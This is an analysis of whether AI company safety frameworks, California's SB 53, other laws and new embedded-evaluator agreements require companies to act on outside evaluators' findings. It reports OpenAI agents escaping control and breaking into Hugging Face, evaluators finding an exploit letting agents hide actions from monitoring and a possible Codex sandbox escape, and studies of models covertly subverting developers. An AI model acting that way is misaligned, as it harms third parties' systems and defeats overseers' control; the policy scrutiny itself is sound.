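SB 53 makes the promises in a large developer's framework legally binding. A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same limit applies to failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident and making a prohibited false statement. Before SB 53, a company that ignored its framework mainly risked damage to its reputation, unless another law applied.

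Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. If a company breached its framework by ignoring an evaluator's finding, the evaluator could alert the Attorney General's office but could not seek the penalty herself. The penalties are also small for these companies. Late in the process, the legislature reduced the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to need a framework. The EU's maximum fine is at least 3% of worldwide turnover.

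The ban on false statements may be more useful to outside evaluators than the duty to follow a framework, because it doesn't depend on how firmly the company worded its promises. The law bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they are following their frameworks. If an evaluator found a serious weakness in a model's safeguards and the company announced that outside testing had found none, the company could be liable even if it had promised nothing about evaluators in its framework.

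A company that kept quiet about the finding would be harder to penalise. The Attorney General would have to show that the omission made some other statement misleading. The company would also have a defence if it made that statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances, which might well be the case if its experts honestly thought the evaluator was wrong.

SB 53 lets developers redact the documents it requires them to publish. They may do so to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information, which investigators might later need, for five years. The required documents do not include an evaluator's report or the company's reply to it, so these rules do not cover either one.

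### Better follow-up for employees

The act protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not stop them from telling the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

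Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for these reports. The company must update the person who made a report every month on its investigation and "the actions taken" in response. Officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except for any that accuse them.

This channel gives employees' reports something close to the treatment that outside findings lack, although the company doesn't have to fix the problem. Outside evaluators can't use it because it is for employees, and the legislature removed contractors from the whistleblower protections late in the process. If the company suppressed an evaluator's warning, she would depend on an employee who knew about it to report it. The employee could do so only if the warning suggested a sufficiently serious danger or the company had broken the act.

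She could also report to the Office of Emergency Services, which accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Most test results would not qualify as incidents. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and Apollo's finding about the early version of Claude Opus 4 came from tests of that type. The exclusion is sensible, since a developer would otherwise have to file an incident report every time a test elicited deception, but it leaves no way to report such findings to the state.

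### How a vague clause limits enforcement

Suppose a large developer writes in its framework that it "may seek input from external evaluators on biological risk where appropriate". OpenAI used similarly optional wording in its SB 53 framework. The developer's own tests put a new model just below its threshold for biological weapons. The developer declines an outside laboratory's offer to test the model because the launch is ten days away. Its transparency report correctly states that no third-party evaluators took part. A month after release, independent researchers show that the model was above the threshold all along.

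The Attorney General would struggle to find a violation:

- The developer followed its framework, because "may" allowed it to refuse the laboratory's offer.
- It published a framework that describes its approach to third parties, and its transparency report was accurate on their involvement.
- Its statement that the model was below the threshold was wrong, but the company believed it and had test results to support it.

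The Attorney General could still argue that the developer's own testing was too poor for its statement to be reasonable, or that the developer broke another part of the framework. Both arguments would require a dispute about the science of testing.

Suppose the framework had said, "An independent laboratory will test every new model for biological risk before release, and we will answer each of its findings in writing." The same conduct would plainly break the promise of testing. If the developer had let the laboratory in and then ignored its warning, it would have broken the promise to answer findings. The Attorney General would only need to ask for the laboratory's report and the company's written answer.

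The law therefore makes firm promises riskier than vague ones without setting a minimum that every company must promise. Companies can also soften a promise that becomes inconvenient. A large developer must review its framework yearly, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. SB 53 does not require the justification to be a good one, so a company could delete its section on third-party review, as xAI did in June 2026, as long as it published the change and gave a reason.

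Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the act with ten principles for governing AI, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. It called the act foundational but limited, and questioned whether a law based on disclosure can adequately address catastrophic risk. The legislature acknowledged this limit, writing that it intended "to create more transparency" and that collective safety would also depend on developers taking due care.

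### The audits that California dropped

California twice came close to requiring audits. In 2024, Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Its final version would have required developers of the models it covered to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The auditor would have assessed the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the bill's safety requirements, listed any failures and recommended improvements. The developer would have published a redacted version of the report and sent a copy to the Attorney General, who could also have requested the unredacted version.

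The audit clause did not require developers to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why they declined them. But an official with the power to sue would have received the auditor's list of failures, so ignoring the list would have been risky.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a working group of experts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53 (2025). *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group ARI, quotes the working group as writing that "transparency alone is insufficient". The working group cited the tobacco industry as an example of companies distorting public understanding despite the available evidence, and concluded that companies' claims needed independent verification.

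In July 2025, amendments to SB 53 added yearly third-party audits of whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the audits would implement the working group's recommendation on third-party assessments. They would not have started until 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (26 August 2025) still listed independent audits under section 22757.14 of the draft. In the version Newsom signed a month later, that section instead requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of frontier models and developers. A shortage of auditors can't fully explain the change, because the audits' 2030 start date was meant to address that.

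The July audit would not have fixed vague clauses, because an auditor checking a framework that said "may" would have had to pass the company in the example above. It would have helped when a company broke a definite promise, since outsiders often have no way to discover such a breach. ARI warned that without third-party verification, the state might enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. The Attorney General can act on a leak, a public incident or a complaint, but no independent party routinely checks whether a company has followed its framework.

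### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

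The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes in its caption, neither written for AI. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, part of the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code concerns public nuisances. The caption does not cite SB 53, but the state could in principle raise a breach of SB 53 under Section 17200, because that section covers unlawful practices.

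IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the state's two claims. In the first, the state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents access other organisations' systems without permission. In the second, it argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. As the article describes them, neither claim concerns a failure to obtain outside assessment or respond to an evaluator.

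The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued its experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. Of the complaint's allegations, this one most resembles a claim under SB 53 that a developer broke its framework. But companies have many unpublished internal policies, and the allegation does not name the Preparedness Framework or the Frontier Governance Framework. The state uses it to argue that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading. OpenAI had said that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, but according to the complaint, for weeks before the attack it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped.

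The state might prefer the older laws for practical reasons. The Hugging Face attack caused no reported deaths, and it may fall well short of the $1 billion in damage that SB 53 uses to define catastrophic risk. The older laws have no such threshold. They also let the court order changes, whereas under SB 53 it can only impose a fine when a company breaks its framework. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. However, the penalties he seeks are only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the state would have to prove 400 violations by one defendant to reach SB 53's maximum for a single breach.

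The complaint also shows how little the state can learn when it relies on a company for information. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these self-reported cases are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. A yearly auditor with access to internal records might have learned about some of these incidents before July, but one who checked only paperwork could have missed them.

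OpenAI disputes the state's portrayal. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI is citing outside scrutiny as evidence of good conduct, but the independent reports came after the damage had occurred. No court has ruled on the allegations.

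Four days before Bonta sued, four non-profits separately sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on that law. The groups could not have sued for penalties under SB 53. They argue that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm and no reliable way to control their systems. If a court accepted that argument, a company that had fully followed its framework could still lose.

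### Illinois, New York and California's other bills

Illinois has gone further than California with SB 315, which calls for yearly independent audits from 2028, two years before those in California's July 2025 draft would have begun. With a fixed yearly audit, the company no longer chooses whether to invite scrutiny. The audit's value to outside evaluators depends on what the auditor checks the company's conduct against. An auditor who judges whether the framework is adequate, and not only whether the company followed it, could point out that it contains no commitments about outside findings. The auditor could also take a sample of the year's outside findings and trace what the company did with each one, which would take fairly little work.

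New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is closer to SB 53. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. SB 53 normally allows 15 days. Under the act, a new state office within the Department of Financial Services will assess developers and publish yearly reports, but developers do not need a yearly independent audit. A permanent office could ask a company how it handled an evaluator's warning, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services has no clear duty to do so. The 72-hour deadline applies to incidents that have occurred, so it does not cover an evaluator's finding that one could happen.

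In its 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have given AI developers an incentive to accept outside checks. The Attorney General could have designated private organisations to certify AI models. Certification was voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The certifying organisation would have examined whether the developer met its standards for preventing such harm, and could have withdrawn the certificate if it did not. A developer that wanted to keep its legal protection would therefore have had a strong reason to fix any problems the organisation found. However, the organisations might have competed for developers' business, and a developer could have chosen the least demanding one.

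The 2025 version of California bill AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state before doing audits required by state law, and would have let the public report misconduct by enrolled auditors. It would not have required developers to undergo audits or fix problems that auditors found. Its rules would matter more if the state also required audits of frontier developers. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for outside auditors nationally, but it is voluntary.

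## The 2026 promises of embedded evaluators

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has since let in a team on terms close to that promise, while OpenAI has agreed narrower terms with four organisations. Both companies have explained in some detail what the evaluators may see and publish, but they have said much less about what they will do with the findings.

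### From a break-in to a pledge

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigate. According to the magazine Mother Jones, they were first given two days on site, then invited back twice, for a total of six days. In their report, which METR dates to 26 August, they found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

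The investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A company that admits evaluators for only a few days can later, perhaps rightly, discount their conclusions as incomplete.

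METR and Redwood also tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. Each sent one researcher, and the test ran from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found an exploit agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to escape its security limits and act with its user's full permissions.

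OpenAI received a 61-page report and told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The findings therefore seem to have led to repairs, but the evaluators had not verified the patches, so the public has only OpenAI's word that they worked. The evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions.

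METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic before the pledges. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's agent monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. The first step in his plan was to bring in embedded evaluators, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators would observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him as promising "employee-like access" to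 internal systems.

Outsiders had good reasons to want this access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside the company long before its release. And many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which an evaluator can't check by questioning the finished model.

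### OpenAI's principles and the White House accord

On 22 September, OpenAI published a document describing what it wants from outside assessors. As Constantin explains, much of it depends on the safety case, a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. A safety case combines specific claims that evidence can test and must state its assumptions and any remaining risk.

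OpenAI wants several assessors to examine different parts of its safety cases, covering training, evaluation, and internal and external use of its models. They would check whether the evidence is sound, whether the team followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception. Other assessors would try to break the safeguards with "grey box" access, meaning partial knowledge of how a system works.

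This role is broader than the one the Preparedness Framework gives outsiders. An assessor who checked whether a team had followed its own safety case would be evaluating OpenAI's conduct as well as its model.

The same document gives labs time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. This delay is sensible when the finding is a working attack on a filter. The case for it is weaker when an assessor finds that a team ignored its own safety conditions, because an attacker would usually gain nothing from knowing that.

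Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". In a post quoted by ITPro, OpenAI says it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls". The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) reports that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee.

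On one reading of the "or" in Anthropic's description, a signatory could keep its word by hiring only evaluators. An auditor would normally check a company's conduct against a set of rules, while an evaluator might test one model and never examine whether the company follows its framework. The descriptions don't make clear whether the auditor has to report to a board committee, which would be a natural place to send an outsider's findings. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor would face no penalty under it.

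### Anthropic's terms for METR

In October, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. In a later Reuters story, carried by CNA as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had become more open.

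On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give METR this access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic worries about leaks of its architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

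Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text. In the spring, Anthropic held a general veto over METR's review of the company's February risk report.

METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows why the categories need to be narrow. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the key evidence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR used about 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews. METR could at least publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which its summer agreement with OpenAI would not have allowed.

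Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this study was separate from the embedded evaluators, so it did not test the new terms. The reported categories include customer data, privileged information and model architecture. If Anthropic also counts details of how it trains its models among them, METR's next report could have gaps just as large.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to fix a problem, whereas METR can publish a finding but cannot make Anthropic act on it. The reported terms do not require Anthropic to reply, correct a risk report or let METR verify a fix.

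### Anthropic's other evaluators

Anthropic is creating three levels of access, and METR is the only evaluator at the highest one. Evaluators at the middle level will receive less information than METR but have similar rights to publish. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish anything.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. For now, SecureBio has less freedom than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives a formal external reviewer, who can publish anything except confidential information.

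Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly. The two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide points out that a group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess.

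Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably large enough to avoid such dependence, but a consultant that hopes to sell more services alongside Anthropic would still have strong reasons to please it. METR, by contrast, takes no payment for its assessments.

### OpenAI's four assessments

On 16 November, the day California sued it over the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, quotes OpenAI's description of the work:

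| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected public and unreleased models, training data and results, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model from that run, records of its behaviour, misalignment monitoring records |
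| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, some researchers |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, not specified further, according to Mother Jones |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. It can also teach a model to cheat if cheating earns the reward, which makes this training run useful for METR to examine. METR sets its own priorities within this one run. It has also preliminarily agreed to a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not yet settled its scope.

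Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access that *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as "scoped". They will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the models' written reasoning would reveal it. Apollo plans to publish two reports.

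Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of an assessor's terms. Transluce staff will work on site for six weeks from early December, without payment from OpenAI. They can examine at least one internal-only model and read models' raw reasoning. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. But Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

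OpenAI and Transluce also intend to run a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, during which Transluce would receive information on how test results influence decisions to release a model. An outsider could use this information to see whether the people who approve a release take notice of unfavourable results, which none of OpenAI's frameworks shows.

Goodfire, by contrast, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. It will also publish what it learns as the work goes on. This may be the quickest way to get a problem fixed, because the finding goes straight to people who can fix it. However, it gives outsiders little basis for judging OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, though he welcomes the extra help.

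### What happens to a finding at OpenAI

If an OpenAI engineer told an Apollo researcher that a monitor was switched off for part of a training run, the public would learn of it only if several conditions were met.

OpenAI keeps a list of employees it has approved to talk to Apollo. Apollo can suggest names, but OpenAI chooses, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If an employee who is not on the list contacts Apollo, NPR reports, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. An unlisted engineer who wanted to raise a concern discreetly would therefore be identified to her employer before she could explain it.

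Apollo also can't publish the engineer's claim on her word alone. Either OpenAI must formally attest to it, or Apollo must establish it independently, perhaps from the monitoring records. OpenAI has a fair reason for this rule, since an engineer may be mistaken about a system she doesn't run. But OpenAI can prevent publication by declining to attest and keeping the relevant records outside the agreed scope. Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had declined, and explain how this limited its conclusions.

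If Apollo does confirm the claim, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. These reasons are legitimate, but an assessor that can't see the withheld information may find it hard to tell whether the reason given is genuine.

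Transluce's terms let OpenAI see the report in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". Nearly everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public, so the second category could cover most of its evidence. Transluce keeps editorial control and can disclose when restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. But it may not publish any results about internal-only models, even though such models were behind the Hugging Face attack. For example, it could not publish a finding that OpenAI's tests missed deception in an internal-only model.

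Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee if that process fails. The committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, including those about models used only inside OpenAI.

This is an important improvement on the Preparedness Framework, which gives the committee no automatic right to see outside findings. Directors who had read Transluce's full report would know when to use the board's power to reverse a decision. Still, the right is part of a six-week pilot, and the committee has not promised to respond to what it reads.

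Neither Transluce's published terms nor the reported terms for the other three assessors commit OpenAI to answering an assessor's report, fixing a problem within a set time or explaining why it rejects a finding. An assessor can escalate a dispute over whether it may publish a sentence, but it has no similar process if the sentence is published and OpenAI ignores it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* had warned in September 2026 that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in real decisions.

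### Objections to the access

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. She said staff interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. With Slack access, they could also read what employees tell one another, including doubts that never reach a formal safety case.

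Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired were more critical. According to Mowshowitz, they believe the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants, and they see it as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. When he asked colleagues why they were having these conversations after Altman had already promised employee-like access, he said, nobody had a good answer.

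The three had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said it fired them for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. They may therefore have a grievance, and Mowshowitz does not claim to know whether the firings were justified. But their main point doesn't depend on their motives, because the published terms show the same limits. Mowshowitz also worries that the firings will discourage other employees from speaking to the assessors, which seems plausible given that approved conversations are an important source of evidence.

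He adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. In September, OpenAI had asked assessors to consider a similar question, whether teams followed the conditions of a safety case. Transluce will see safety case documents, but its job is to judge the tests.

METR had proposed a much broader alignment assessment in October. It would survey misalignment across a developer's models to understand the worst its agents might plausibly do. METR also asked to analyse internal incidents, with Hugging Face as its example. It wrote that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including training code. A separate METR proposal called for private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about access limits and redactions.

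OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment would be "less expansive" than this proposal. Under the narrower scope, METR might have no right to see the records if a model misbehaved in a different training run or while staff were using it for their own work. OpenAI could then truthfully report that METR had found no serious problem in the run it examined, and this might reassure readers about the company as a whole.

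Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, called METR's assignment extremely narrow. He still considered the four collaborations reasonable and thought they would be good if OpenAI treated them as a first step.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on an approved list. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators and help establish good practice.

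This defence has some merit, because the field is young and an outsider with broad access could leak secrets deliberately or through poor security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI offered so much less than Altman had promised, since Anthropic faced the same problem and gave METR much broader access a month earlier. Transluce also plans to document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard the AI Evaluator Forum has already published.

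### Promises outside the frameworks

None of this appears to be in a frontier safety framework. Anthropic's and OpenAI's current frameworks predate the September pledges. The embedded evaluators work under contracts, and the promises that led to them are in essays, blog posts and posts on X.

Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord, but the pledge of employee-like access came from Anthropic and OpenAI. The current frameworks of Google, Meta and xAI predate the accord. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists six company signatories, which do not include Microsoft or Amazon.

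The choice of document matters in practice. OpenAI could let Apollo's four-month pilot and Transluce's six-week pilot end without departing from either of its frameworks. California's penalty for breaking a published framework also doesn't apply to a promise made only in a post on X. The state would instead have to show that the promise itself was false or misleading, which is much harder when the company can say it is still working to fulfill the promise.

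OpenAI is already rewriting its Preparedness Framework, so it could add the terms it has given Transluce, such as sending every assessor's unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic could likewise add METR's right to publish without a veto to its own framework. Neither change would require a new agreement about how to test a model, and withdrawing the right later would then require a public revision.

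## How the commitments compare, and how vague they are

The ten main texts differ most on whether a company must invite outsiders and least on what it owes them afterwards. In the table, "duty" marks mandatory wording, even if it covers only a few cases. "Discretionary" marks wording that lets the company decide whether to act, or whether the condition for acting has been met. "Silence" means the text has no clause on the point. The table leaves out computer security audits and incidents that have already caused harm.

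| Text | 1. Must the company obtain outside assessment? | 2. Who receives the finding, and when? | 3. What weight does it carry? | 4. Must the company answer? | 5. Does anyone follow it until resolved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Duty if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks, otherwise discretionary | Discretionary: two officers get "any available" feedback before deciding | Silence | Silence | Silence |
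| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Discretionary | Duty for expert opinions the advisory group requested, silence on test results | Discretionary: part of "holistic" evidence | Silence | Discretionary: review of safeguards on "reasonable evidence" of failure |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Discretionary | Discretionary | Discretionary | Silence | Discretionary: new assessment if the case is "materially undermined" |
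| Google DeepMind | Discretionary | Silence | Discretionary: reviewed "as appropriate" | Silence | Discretionary: "may" update safeguards |
| Meta | Discretionary | Discretionary: "might prompt discussions" | Silence | Silence | Discretionary: updates its report if it decides the risk has changed |
| xAI | Silence | Silence | Silence | Silence | Discretionary: "may" test again |
| Microsoft | Discretionary | Duty: capability results go to executives before release | Silence | Silence | Silence |
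| Amazon | Discretionary | Duty for results above a threshold: three named leaders | Silence | Silence | Discretionary: "rapid remediation", with no deadline |
| EU code of practice | Duty, with two exceptions | Duty: the AI Office, by release or up to 15 business days later | Duty to take it into account, weight left open | Duty to explain to the AI Office, silence towards the evaluator | Discretionary: update if the case is "materially undermined" |
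| California's SB 53 | Duty to describe an approach, not to obtain an assessment | Silence | Silence | Silence | Silence |

None of the texts requires a company to track a finding until the company resolves it. Only the EU code requires any response, and that response goes to a regulator.

Illinois will add a yearly audit in 2028, but its scope looks narrow. The clause calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). The same section requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties, much as SB 53 does. An auditor could therefore pass a company whose framework contains no commitments about outside findings.

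### One finding, ten texts

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Monday 1 March 2027 and relies on filters to stop it from helping someone make a biological weapon. On 8 February, a laboratory the company has hired reports that one method of attack got past the filters in 60 of 200 attempts. The company is large enough to fall under SB 53 and has signed the EU code.

None of the ten texts requires the company to acknowledge the report by any particular date. The only dates that matter come from the two legal texts and depend on the launch:

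| Date | What the company must do | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Send the AI Office a Model Report explaining whether and how the laboratory's input informed the decision. An interim version may be enough. | EU code |
| 1 March | Publish a transparency report that says how far outside evaluators were involved | SB 53 |
| 22 March | Send the full Model Report, with the laboratory's own report if one is available, if the company sent only an interim version on 1 March | EU code |

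The last date is calculated without adjusting for public holidays. By coincidence, the EU code's limit of 30 business days on delaying publication would normally also run out on 22 March, if the limit covers evaluators who tested a model before release.

The company's obligations before 1 March depend on whose framework it follows. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the most demanding. Sixty successes in 200 attempts would surely count as "reasonable evidence" that safeguards are failing, so OpenAI would have to review the safeguards. But its leadership could still finish the review, decide that the filters were sufficient and release the model on schedule.

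If the model had reached one of Google's thresholds, an unnamed governance body at the company would have to find the remaining risk acceptable. Amazon's senior leaders would have to review an evaluation of the safeguards. Neither company's framework requires these decision-makers to see the laboratory's figure. Microsoft's executives should see it if staff treat it as part of the capability evaluation, but a test of filters might not count as part of that evaluation.

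Under Anthropic's policy, a single test result does not start any process. The finding might appear in the next Risk Report, which could be months away. Anthropic would have to fix or report the shortfall if an earlier Risk Report had significantly overstated how strong the filters were. xAI would have to judge the risk acceptable before releasing the model, but could decide not to test the filters again.

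Only Meta's framework gives a figure that can be compared with the laboratory's. Its illustrative standard requires a model to respond safely at least 40% of the time against each typical attack. The filters blocked 70% of the laboratory's attempts, so the model would pass by that standard. The comparison is rough because Meta's figure applies to a particular test, but it shows that a result that seems alarming can be within a company's limits.

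The company could therefore release the model on 1 March with its filters unchanged and comply with all ten texts, provided it honestly and reasonably judged the risk acceptable. It would have to give the AI Office an explanation, perhaps that real attackers were unlikely to discover the method. The public might learn only that an outside laboratory had taken part, and the laboratory might hear nothing back.

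### Which kinds of vagueness matter most

The texts are vague in five ways. The company often judges for itself whether a trigger has been met, and the texts don't specify how much weight a finding carries. There is also no duty to reply to the evaluator, no deadline for acting on the finding and no record that it has been resolved.

The lack of a duty to reply matters most, because a reply with reasons would expose much of the other vagueness. If the company had to tell the laboratory that it considered the attack unrealistic, the laboratory could check whether an ordinary user could carry out the attack. The reply would also show how much weight the company gave the result. If the company promised a repair, the laboratory would know what to test.

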